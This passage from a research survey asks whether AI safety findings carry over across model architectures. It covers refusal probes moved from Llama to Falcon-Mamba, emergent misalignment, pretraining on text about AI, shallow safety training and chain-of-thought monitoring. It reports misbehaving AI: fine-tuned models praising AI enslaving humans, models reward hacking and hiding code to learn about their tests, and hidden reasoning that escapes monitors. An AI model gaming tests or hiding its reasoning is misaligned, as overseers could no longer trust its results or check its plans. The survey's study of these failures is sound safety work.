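The gate was also a poor guide to what the heads did. Changing the gate signal used to identify the first set of heads shifted the error by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing those heads' output shifted it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

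Jiang and Zhang did not see the same pattern in the original Mamba or in four Pythia transformers, and suspect that sharing a gate spreads the work over several groups of heads. The contrast with the original Mamba is only partial, because switching off channels outside the selected set also stopped that model from retrieving a fact planted in a long text, so more than one group of channels mattered there as well. They recommend a quick check of any such result by selecting components with a second rule, then switching off the ones that the two selections don't share.

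### Carrying a harm probe from Llama to Falcon-Mamba

A tool trained on one model can work on another if researchers first learn a map between the two models' activations. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues did this for steering vectors, including vectors for refusing harmful prompts, in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). They used flexible maps, and their models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which are all transformers.

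Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tried a stricter translation across a larger gap, from Llama 3.1 to Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention. They ran the same prompts through both models, which gave each prompt a vector x in Llama and a vector y in Falcon-Mamba. They then looked for the rotation Q that brought the two sets of vectors closest together:

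minimise Σ |Qxᵢ − yᵢ|², with QᵀQ = I

The condition on the right means Q preserves lengths and angles, so (Qa)·(Qb) = a·b for any vectors a and b. A flexible linear map doesn't have to meet this condition, so it can stretch some directions and shrink others.

The difference matters because a flexible map can create a match between the models. Suppose Llama had no general representation of harm, only faint and separate signals for weapons, fraud and poisons. A flexible map could enlarge and combine these signals until they resembled Falcon-Mamba's representation of harm, and Llama's probe would then seem to have transferred. A rotation keeps the faint signals faint and the angles between them unchanged, so it can align the two models' vectors only if they already form nearly the same shape.

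After the rotation, the harm probe trained on Llama separated harmful from harmless prompts in Falcon-Mamba with an AUROC of 1.00. That result alone is weak evidence that the two models have similar representations overall, because a rotation can align any one direction with any other. If both models strongly separate harmful from harmless prompts, a rotation fitted to a mixture of both kinds of prompt will tend to align that separation, even if the models' representations have little else in common.

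The tests on kinds of harm left out of the fitting are more informative. On the hardest category, the transferred probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78. Averaged over all eight categories, both scored 0.95. The two probes therefore did well and badly on the same kinds of request. When Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation to mismatched pairs, with x and y from different prompts, the transferred probe scored only 0.33, which is worse than guessing. Transfer evidently depends on fitting the rotation to the same prompts in both models.

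Bosco and Srinivasan also studied the refusal direction, which is the average activity on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Their interventions gave evidence that this direction helps cause refusal, even when transferred from one architecture to the other. But they had to estimate it from the output of attention in a transformer and from the output of the state-space block in Falcon-Mamba, in both cases before the layer adds its result to the residual stream. When they strengthened a direction estimated from the residual stream itself, the model tended to produce broken text.

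Changing where the direction was applied made little difference, so the problem lay in the estimate of the direction itself. A likely reason is that the residual stream also contains everything that earlier layers have added. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in wording and topic as well as in harm, so the average difference between them in the residual stream may include much that is unrelated to refusal.

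A probe can detect harm at a site that does not control refusal. A probe could also detect harm from Falcon-Mamba's gate, with an AUROC of 0.95, but holding the gate constant left refusals unchanged. Jiang and Zhang's gate signal was similarly easy to read but had little effect.

This is the best evidence so far that a trained safety tool can transfer from an attention model to a state-space model. The transfer still requires access to the new model's activity on matching prompts and some knowledge of where to measure it. Both models had also learned from human text and been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the test changed the architecture but not these parts of the training.

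### Is there one refusal direction to transfer?

Even in transformers, refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Some concerned crime or hate speech, while others had nothing to do with harm, such as declining a question that was incomplete or that assumed the model had a body.

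Joad and colleagues calculated a direction for each kind of refusal. In Gemma, two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so the directions were clearly different. The directions for safety refusals were more like one another than like the directions for refusals due to incomplete questions or missing abilities.

Yet steering along any of the eleven directions had almost the same effect. As Joad and colleagues increased the strength, the models refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. One made a model say that it was not human, another made it express confusion, and others led it to cite the law or give moral objections. The different kinds of refusal shared a small core of sparse autoencoder features, and each also had features of its own, which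 may explain this pattern.

If eleven different directions all make a model refuse, a transferred vector that makes it refuse may not be the counterpart of the original. Bosco and Srinivasan accept that refusal covers several dimensions and describe theirs as one dominant axis. Their probe results are more specific than a steering result would be, but they concern harmful requests, so we can't infer from them whether other kinds of refusal are arranged the same way. One could test this by calculating all eleven directions in Falcon-Mamba and checking whether the angles between them match those in a transformer, since a rotation preserves angles.

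### What breaks in mixture-of-experts models

These tools can run into problems even when a model keeps its attention layers. Barez and colleagues point out that changing the activity in one layer of a mixture-of-experts model may lead later layers to choose different experts to process the token. The measured effect then combines the direct effect of the change with the effect of the new experts. There are also far more possible circuits to search, since a layer that picks 8 of 256 experts can do so in about 400 trillion ways.

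In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the first problem in two such models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They replaced experts in up to three layers and recorded how far the model's preference between two possible answers shifted. They also tried to predict each shift from gradients, which measure how fast the preference changes as the output moves gradually from the old expert's to the new one's. Researchers use such predictions to choose which parts of a model to test, because testing every possible change would take too long. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's automatic search on Mamba also relied on gradients.

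This shortcut fails when a layer switches experts. Suppose the preference rises steadily by 2 during the replacement, but also jumps by 1 halfway through, when a later layer switches experts. The slope is 2 at every sampled point, so the prediction is 2, but the true change is 3. Sampling more points doesn't help, because none of them falls on the jump. In Qwen3.6, going from five samples to twenty left the average error almost unchanged.

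Xu and colleagues then kept the later experts fixed and made the same replacements. The average error fell from 0.0553 to 0.0002 in Qwen3.6 and from 0.1215 to 0.0014 in Gemma 4, even though the replacements kept more than 90% of their usual effect on average. So nearly all of the error came from switching experts. Keeping the experts fixed is useful for diagnosis, but people don't run the models that way in practice.

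The paper's own method adds an estimate of the switching effect to the gradient prediction. This reduced the error by 60% to 63% in Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% in Gemma 4, but at present it takes more compute than running the altered model. Direct experiments still work on mixture-of-experts models, but gradient prediction, a low-compute way to decide which experiments to run, has become less reliable. *RouterInterp* (2026) offers a method for interpreting the choice of experts, to be combined with existing tools for the rest of the network. Anyone tracing circuits in Kimi K3 would have to deal with expert switching and recurrent layers together.

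### What breaks in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models raise a different problem of when to measure or intervene. Barez and colleagues note that because these models update the text many times, the usual methods may have no single next token to examine.

*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) adapted sparse autoencoders and steering to four diffusion models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. The activity in these models changes as they fill in more of the text, so the researchers trained the autoencoders on examples with every proportion of tokens hidden. They then tracked the features for topic, sentiment and style while the models wrote.

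These properties developed at very different times. In MDLM, a small model, topic features completed half their growth after 2% of the steps, while sentiment features took 23%. In Dream, none of the features grew until the last quarter of the process. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because Dream's developers started from an autoregressive model.

Earlier methods, borrowed from autoregressive models, steered with the same strength at every step. Zhou and colleagues found that this made the text worse, especially when they steered two properties at once, because much of the steering came before a property had begun to form or after the model had settled it. They therefore divided the process into blocks and set the strength in each block b according to how much the relevant features normally grew there:

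strength in block b = growth in block b / growth in the fastest block

In MDLM, 71% of the growth in topic features came in the first of eight blocks. The steering schedule gave that block full strength and scaled the others in proportion to their share of the growth. Across seven steering tasks, this schedule balanced control and quality better than constant steering did.

The method carries over to all four models, but its settings don't. MDLM's schedule for topic would put most of the steering at the start, before the corresponding features in Dream have begun to grow. Monitoring could have the same problem, since a probe that relied on such features might detect nothing halfway through Dream's generation, even if the finished text had the property it was meant to detect.

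## Which behaviours depend on human text or word-by-word generation?

Researchers can test a probe or a steering method on a new architecture, but they can't observe the behaviour of an AI that nobody has built. They therefore have to ask what produces a behaviour in the models they have. The four findings discussed here seem to depend largely on the human text that models learn from and on writing one token at a time, and less on attention.

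### Emergent misalignment

A small set of bad examples can change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant answered a user's request with insecure code and didn't mention the security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as expected. It also began giving harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans and praising Nazi ideology.

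On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues compared the misaligned models, which had been fine-tuned on insecure code, with three control groups. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so, but didn't show the same broad misalignment. The third group was trained on the same insecure code, but in its training examples the user had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching purposes. These models also stayed largely normal. Since the code was identical, the difference must have come from the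 request, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intention.

The effect doesn't depend on earlier training as a chat assistant. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, which had only learned to predict text, although they had to embed their questions in the code of a web application to keep the model from answering with more code.

A popular explanation of emergent misalignment, summarised in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), is that the model adopts a character. While learning to predict human text, a model learns to imitate many sorts of people and fictional characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Secretly flawed code is more typical of a malicious or sarcastic character than of a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on such code moves the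 model towards such a character, which it then keeps when answering other questions. Costa and Vicente cite a team that found a feature inside a model that was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The team could make emergent misalignment stronger or weaker by steering with that feature.

Costa and Vicente conclude from their own experiments that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to portray different characters, in addition to any move towards a bad one. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale in 19% of its answers. This rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, but also to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, so some of the damage evidently comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

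### Does the whole character change?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the explanation based on character. For 822 prompts that people had typed into a chatbot, they measured the distance between the original model's internal activity on each prompt and its average activity on the fine-tuning data. Prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73.

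That figure overstates how well one can predict the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 before calculating the correlation, and reported it for the layer where it was strongest. But the correlation held across many layers and was almost absent before fine-tuning.

They also found that changing the format of the training data, but not its content, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They did this by rewriting bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. Betley and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained a model on number sequences that another model had written under instructions to be evil. The misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

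Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models with models they had only instructed to be evil. The instructed models were more harmful on average, but the harm did not consistently fall with distance from the fine-tuning data. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.08 across four instructed models, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. The correlations for the instructed models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, so in one of the four the evil instruction produced much the same pattern as fine-tuning.

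These results are good evidence against a general switch to an evil character that appears in every conversation, but they are compatible with a character that appears mainly in situations resembling the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Models trained on a mix of insecure code and helpful, harmless answers looked aligned in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned coding. They did so more often when insecure code made up a larger share of the training data.

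In July, *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) raised a broader concern that the effect might depend on superficial properties of the data. Rao and colleagues trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just forty safe examples greatly reduced the model's harmful answers, and the second round of risky advice did not bring them back. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the harmful answers returned in the second round of risky advice. They also found that sudden changes in the trained weights, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment, did not reliably accompany changes in behaviour.

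Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than others have said. Their results weaken claims about rapid recovery more than claims about the original effect, which they reproduced. Answer length can't explain the difference Betley and colleagues found between requested and unrequested insecure code, because the answers were the same in both cases. A single misalignment rate does seem to mean little without a description of the training data and the test questions.

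### Emergent misalignment outside the standard transformer

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication in a pure Mamba, RWKV or diffusion language model. The nearest evidence comes from hybrid models. The models Costa and Vicente tested include a large version of Qwen3.5. Only 15 of its 60 layers use full attention, according to Qwen's model card. GPT-4o rated each model's answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

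| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3, a transformer | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5, a hybrid | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Compared with secure code, insecure code lowered the hybrid's score by 30 points and Qwen3's by 21. Li and colleagues also tested a smaller Qwen3.5 with the same proportion of recurrent layers, and its harmful answers followed the same pattern of distance as the transformers'. Neither paper was designed to study architecture, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 also differ in size and training. But both hybrids showed the effect, which suggests that it doesn't depend on having full attention in every layer.

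Human text is a more likely requirement. Insecure code, reckless investment tips and advice to skip medical treatment have little in common as strings of tokens, but people regard them all as ways of harming someone who trusts you, and a model can learn that grouping from what people write. Li and colleagues explain which prompts the harmful behaviour spreads to, but their account still depends on human text, because the model also learned which prompts are similar from its training text.

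### What models learn from text about AI

Human writing also contains a lot about AI, including novels about murderous computers and technical papers on how AI might deceive its developers. A model trained on this material and then told "You are an AI assistant" may behave like the AIs described in it. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four transformers from scratch. All four had the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, and differed only in what their data contained about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove documents about AI or about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which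 described AIs in difficult situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model. The artificial documents covered situations like those in one group of questions, but not those in a second group, which came from a textbook.

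| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions that the documents didn't cover. The bad examples had little effect. Random guessing would select the misaligned action half the time, so 51% doesn't show a clear preference for misbehaviour. The model trained on very little text about AI still chose the misaligned action in 31% of the covered situations, so those choices must have had other causes. The misaligned options also offered things useful for many goals, such as resources or avoiding shutdown, and people in stories want those too.

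The benefit of the good examples lasted through later training as a chat assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training. They could do only one training run for each set of data, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

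In March 2026, OpenAI tested the method on a more capable model in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on 230,000 of the same artificial documents, about 340 million tokens. One version was trained on the good documents, another on the bad ones and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

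On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. In chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad documents were usually about equally aligned, and both did at least as well as the version that had seen neither. On one test, the version trained on bad documents did better than the one trained on good documents. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as attempting impossible coding tasks without cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

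The amount of text probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding about 500 million tokens near the end of training, which isn't much more than OpenAI used. The larger differences are that OpenAI's model went through extensive reinforcement learning and more realistic tests. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents of either kind may make the subject of alignment more prominent, so the model learns good behaviour more easily later.

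Tice and colleagues changed only the training data, so we can be confident that text about AI affected their models' choices. All four models were transformers, so the experiment can't show that architecture is irrelevant. But the proposed mechanism requires only a system that learns from text how characters behave and then plays one of them. A Mamba or diffusion model trained on the same documents should be able to do that. An AI that had never read about AI would have no expectations about how AIs behave to fulfil.

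One result makes it harder to explain both findings in the same way. If the bad character in emergent misalignment came from stories about rogue AI, training on text about good AI should make a model more resistant to emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested this and found no such benefit. The character may come from human villains instead, or later fine-tuning may overwhelm what the model learned earlier.

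### Safety training and the first words of an answer

The order in which a model writes affects what it learns from safety training. This training often shows the model harmful requests paired with complete refusals. Qi and colleagues found that it mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) offers an explanation based on how these models continue a text.

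Suppose a developer trains a model to answer a request x with a refusal made up of the tokens r₁, r₂ and so on. Training reduces the loss:

L = −Σ log P(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

For each token, this training raises the score of the correct choice by an amount proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives it. Before safety training, the model might give "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of the refusal "Sorry, I can't help with that". Once the text reads "Sorry, I can't help with", it might give "that" a probability of 0.95. The increase is therefore proportional to 0.98 for the first word and 0.05 for the last, about a twentieth as much. So the model mainly learns to start refusing, and it completes the refusal using its existing ability to continue a text.

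Lyu and colleagues call this ability autoregressive consistency. They assume that, after enough tokens, the original model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. They then prove that the model's predictions at those later positions respond only weakly to a change in its parameters:

size of response < C√(2ε)

C is the maximum response of the model's raw scores. If ε is 0.02, the response is less than a fifth of C, so training has little influence on the later words.

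Real models meet the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few words but levelled off at around 0.5, because there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence. This makes ε 0.5 and the limit C itself, which is too loose to be informative. The simpler argument still applies, since a token with a probability of 0.5 receives about half the push of a very unlikely one. The theory therefore explains why safety training should affect the first words most, but not why it should barely affect the later ones.

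This argument doesn't depend on attention, so a Mamba model trained one token at a time on the same examples of refusals should also learn mainly how to begin a refusal. The data matter too, because refusals tend to open with the same few phrases. If they all began differently, the model would have more to learn from the words that followed.

A diffusion language model doesn't necessarily generate the opening words of an answer first, but the partly completed answer at each step still influences how it fills the remaining gaps. In both diffusion and word-by-word models, safety training can fail when a partly written answer already contains unsafe material. In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma (2026) therefore trained diffusion models to turn such partial answers into safe ones. They report that this greatly reduced the failures and had little effect on the models'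 other abilities.

Lyu and colleagues propose much the same remedy for autoregressive models: training them to return to a refusal from any point in an answer. In both cases, the model bases the rest of its answer on what it has already produced. That tendency is probably general, because a system that ignored its own unfinished work could hardly write anything coherent. The concentration in the first words results from writing left to right. Block diffusion models, which complete one block of text after another, may fall in between.

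### Why overseers can read a model's reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why overseers can check a model's chain of thought for signs of a harmful plan. It distinguishes tasks where the model has to write down its reasoning from tasks where it only tends to.

A sufficiently long calculation in a transformer has to pass through the written text because of how information moves between layers. Within one pass, each layer can use only the results of lower layers. Attention lets a later position use results from an earlier one, but it never carries a result from a higher layer down to a lower one. A finished result can re-enter at the first layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it. A model with 100 layers can therefore complete a chain of at most about 100 steps without writing anything, or about 100,000 steps if it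 writes 1,000 tokens.

This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, because a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think models write understandable notes by default because they learned from human language and tend to use words as people do.

In the second kind of task, where writing is optional, a model's written reasoning is less dependable for oversight but still useful. Models that exploited a flaw in a test have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) reports that models have trouble leaving information out of their reasoning even when instructed to. A harmless-looking chain of thought is still weak evidence of safety, because the model may have done the incriminating reasoning without writing it down, and some dangerous actions need hardly any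 reasoning.

A model's notes could become unreadable without any change of architecture. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the notes in clear English, and earlier experiments found that language can drift under this kind of training. Rewarding notes that look good may teach the model to write acceptable notes that no longer reflect how it reaches its answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up, warned in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end oversight based on reading these notes.

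A different architecture could remove a model's need to write out its reasoning. One option is to run the same layers several times before producing each token, which researchers call recurrent depth or a looped transformer. A model that runs its 100 layers four times can complete chains of about 400 steps between one token and the next. A more radical option is to feed the model's internal vectors back in as its next input, instead of tokens. The model would then have no fixed limit on how long it could reason without writing, and overseers would have to interpret the vectors. Diffusion models that refine noisy vectors could raise the same problem, since they can pass information between steps as vectors rather than text.

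### Hidden reasoning in OpenAI's Astra

At least one leading model appears to have moved some way in this direction. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's Astra but meant the model would reveal less of its thinking. The report relied on an anonymous source, who identified the technique as recurrent depth, according to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in internal activity that people can't read. *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) notes that neuralese can be faster than writing in English because it packs in more information.

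The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if the report was true. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that the model uses recurrence.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down most of any long calculation. Suppose GPT-4 could complete 100 steps before writing a token. Astra could then complete at most 200, so a problem that took 100,000 steps would require at least 500 written tokens. The figure is less reassuring about short calculations, because a more capable model may achieve much more in 200 steps than GPT-4 could. It also doesn't measure how much Astra writes when it doesn't have to. Some of Astra's critics worry less about this model than about the precedent, since a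 company that has accepted some hidden reasoning to improve performance may accept more.

Developers of other closed models disclose too little about their designs for outsiders to tell whether they do the same. Readable reasoning is therefore already less secure than when Korbak and colleagues described it in 2025, even though Astra's reported design is still a kind of transformer.

### The likeliest ingredient in each case

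| Finding | What it most likely depends on | How sure we can be |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Human text, which links one kind of harm with others | Fairly sure that it doesn't need full attention in every layer; less sure about human text, because no experiment has removed it |
| Expectations about how AI behaves | Training text that describes AI | Very sure for answers to multiple-choice questions; unsure whether it matters much in realistic use |
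| Safety training concentrated in the first words | Writing one token at a time, together with refusals that open in similar ways | Fairly sure, though the mathematical explanation is only approximate |
| Readable reasoning | Limited depth, human text, and training that leaves the reasoning readable | Very sure that it can be lost, since developers can change any of the three |

In the scheme adapted from Mariscal, most of these ingredients belong in the lower rows, but a different kind of model could lose some of the findings and keep others. A Mamba model trained on human text in the usual way would probably share all four. A diffusion model trained on the same text would probably share the first two, but its safety training would have to be done differently, and its reasoning might be harder to follow.

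An AI that had never learned from human text should have no expectations about how AIs behave, and any notes it wrote would probably be unreadable. It could still show something like emergent misalignment if its earlier training had given it another reason to group harmful actions together, for example by rewarding it for deceiving others in many different tasks.

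## Which failures have appeared in systems that are not language models?

Many AI systems have never learned from human text. Long before language models became capable, researchers trained programs to play games, label photographs and move simulated bodies, and published accounts of what went wrong. These systems were narrow, so they could not have shown many kinds of failure. But when one of them fails in the same way as a language model, we can rule out that it was imitating people or stories about AI.

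Game-playing agents and image classifiers are only partly separate from language models, since most of them are also neural networks that learn by gradient descent. Evolved programs differ more, because the computer produces them by making random changes to a population of programs, keeping the ones that score best and repeating. In every case, though, a person chose what to score.

### Reward hacking without human text

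Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the best-known case in 2016. An agent had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets rather than for progress along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared soon after it hit them, and it circled there, hitting them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average the agent scored about 20% more than human players.

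In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to learn a reward from people's judgments instead of writing a score by hand. Viewers compared pairs of short video clips, and a network learned to predict which clip they would prefer. One task was to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand. The agent learned to put the hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping on a flat screen. The viewers couldn't judge depth well, so the researchers added lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

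*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes an experiment from the 1990s in which Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures. He scored them on how fast they moved over the ground. He got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel a bit further. Tall creatures started with more potential energy, and falling converted it into speed. Letting each creature settle before measuring its speed fixed the problem.

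The three loopholes were a target that reappeared, a camera that couldn't show depth, and height that carried no penalty. Although they differ in detail, in each case a search process found an easy way to raise the score, as Skalse and colleagues' theorem on proxy rewards would lead us to expect. Sims's creatures are the most useful example here because they show that reward hacking requires neither gradient descent nor human text. We can't use such examples to estimate how often reward hacking happens, since people collect the surprising runs and forget the ordinary ones.

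Most newer cases come from language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several, including a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it would face. The evaluator METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models in four controlled environments could learn shortcuts such as changing an exposed score field. A model's normal performance score sometimes stayed level or rose as the shortcut became more common, so these failures may not show in the results, whereas the boat's problem was obvious after a minute of watching.

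### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

An agent can also go wrong when the reward is exactly right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. It was a feed-forward network whose only input was the pixels on the screen.

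In training, the software generated many different levels but always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agent became good at getting there. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right and fetching the coin had always earned the same reward in training, so the network could not learn from the reward which of the two its designers meant.

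To see how much ambiguity was needed, they trained more agents and varied how often the coin appeared in a random place. Placing it randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomness reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent could learn to find coins anywhere if the training coins were spread over the rightmost fifth of the level.

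The agent trained only on coins at the end was not completely indifferent to them, since it missed them less often than a policy that couldn't see them would have. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, found that its own standard agent did 3.63% better than expected, but suggested a simpler explanation than interest in coins. An agent that has learned to avoid monsters and lava survives longer, so it may run into more coins by accident. The follow-up also reports that an agent that kept learning in the test levels, without receiving any reward there, generalised to the right goal.

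### A wrong goal or a lost ability?

An agent that fell into the first pit after the coin moved would also have scored badly, but it would have lost an ability. Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that separates the two failures, so they compared two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that it is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is following a rule that isn't aimed at anything:

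p(τ | goal-directed) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p(τ | not goal-directed) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and the second over possible rules d, and η is the prior weight of each. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new situation and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second.

A test of the definition used a small grid where an agent has to reach a particular square. The first two columns are negative logarithms, so a lower number means the explanation fits the path better.

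| What the policy does | Goal-directed | Not goal-directed | Probability that it is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when its starting square changes | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second and third policies both fail, but only the second appears to pursue a goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it also requires a list of possible goals with sensible weights. For CoinRun, they relied on observing the agent's behavior. They argue that a wrong goal is the more dangerous failure because the agent can pursue it using everything it has learned.

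Even in CoinRun, it was unclear what "the agent's goal" referred to, because the network's two outputs had learned different things. The actor chose the moves, and the critic estimated how much reward lay ahead and guided the actor's training. In a test on 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

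Agents learned different proxies in other games. In one, the agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. This is a small example of a system pursuing a resource after it stopped being useful, and the system's training included no human ideas about wealth or power.

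In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was consistent with pursuing either the color or the shape, so the preference for color must have come from the network and the way it learned. A different architecture might well have preferred lines. An ambiguous reward can therefore produce a wrong goal in general, but which wrong goal it produces may depend on the system's design.

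Image classifiers have a similar problem. Højmark and colleagues describe one that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture. The hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, just as the right-hand wall predicted the coin's position. But a classifier only labels images, so it is hard to say whether this one had the wrong goal or had failed to learn what pneumonia looks like. Langosco and colleagues chose to study reinforcement learning because it makes that distinction easier to draw.

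### Swapping the architecture of a Go program

An experiment in the board game Go changed the architecture and looked for the same failure. We need this kind of experiment because the boat and CoinRun examples don't show what would have happened with a different network.

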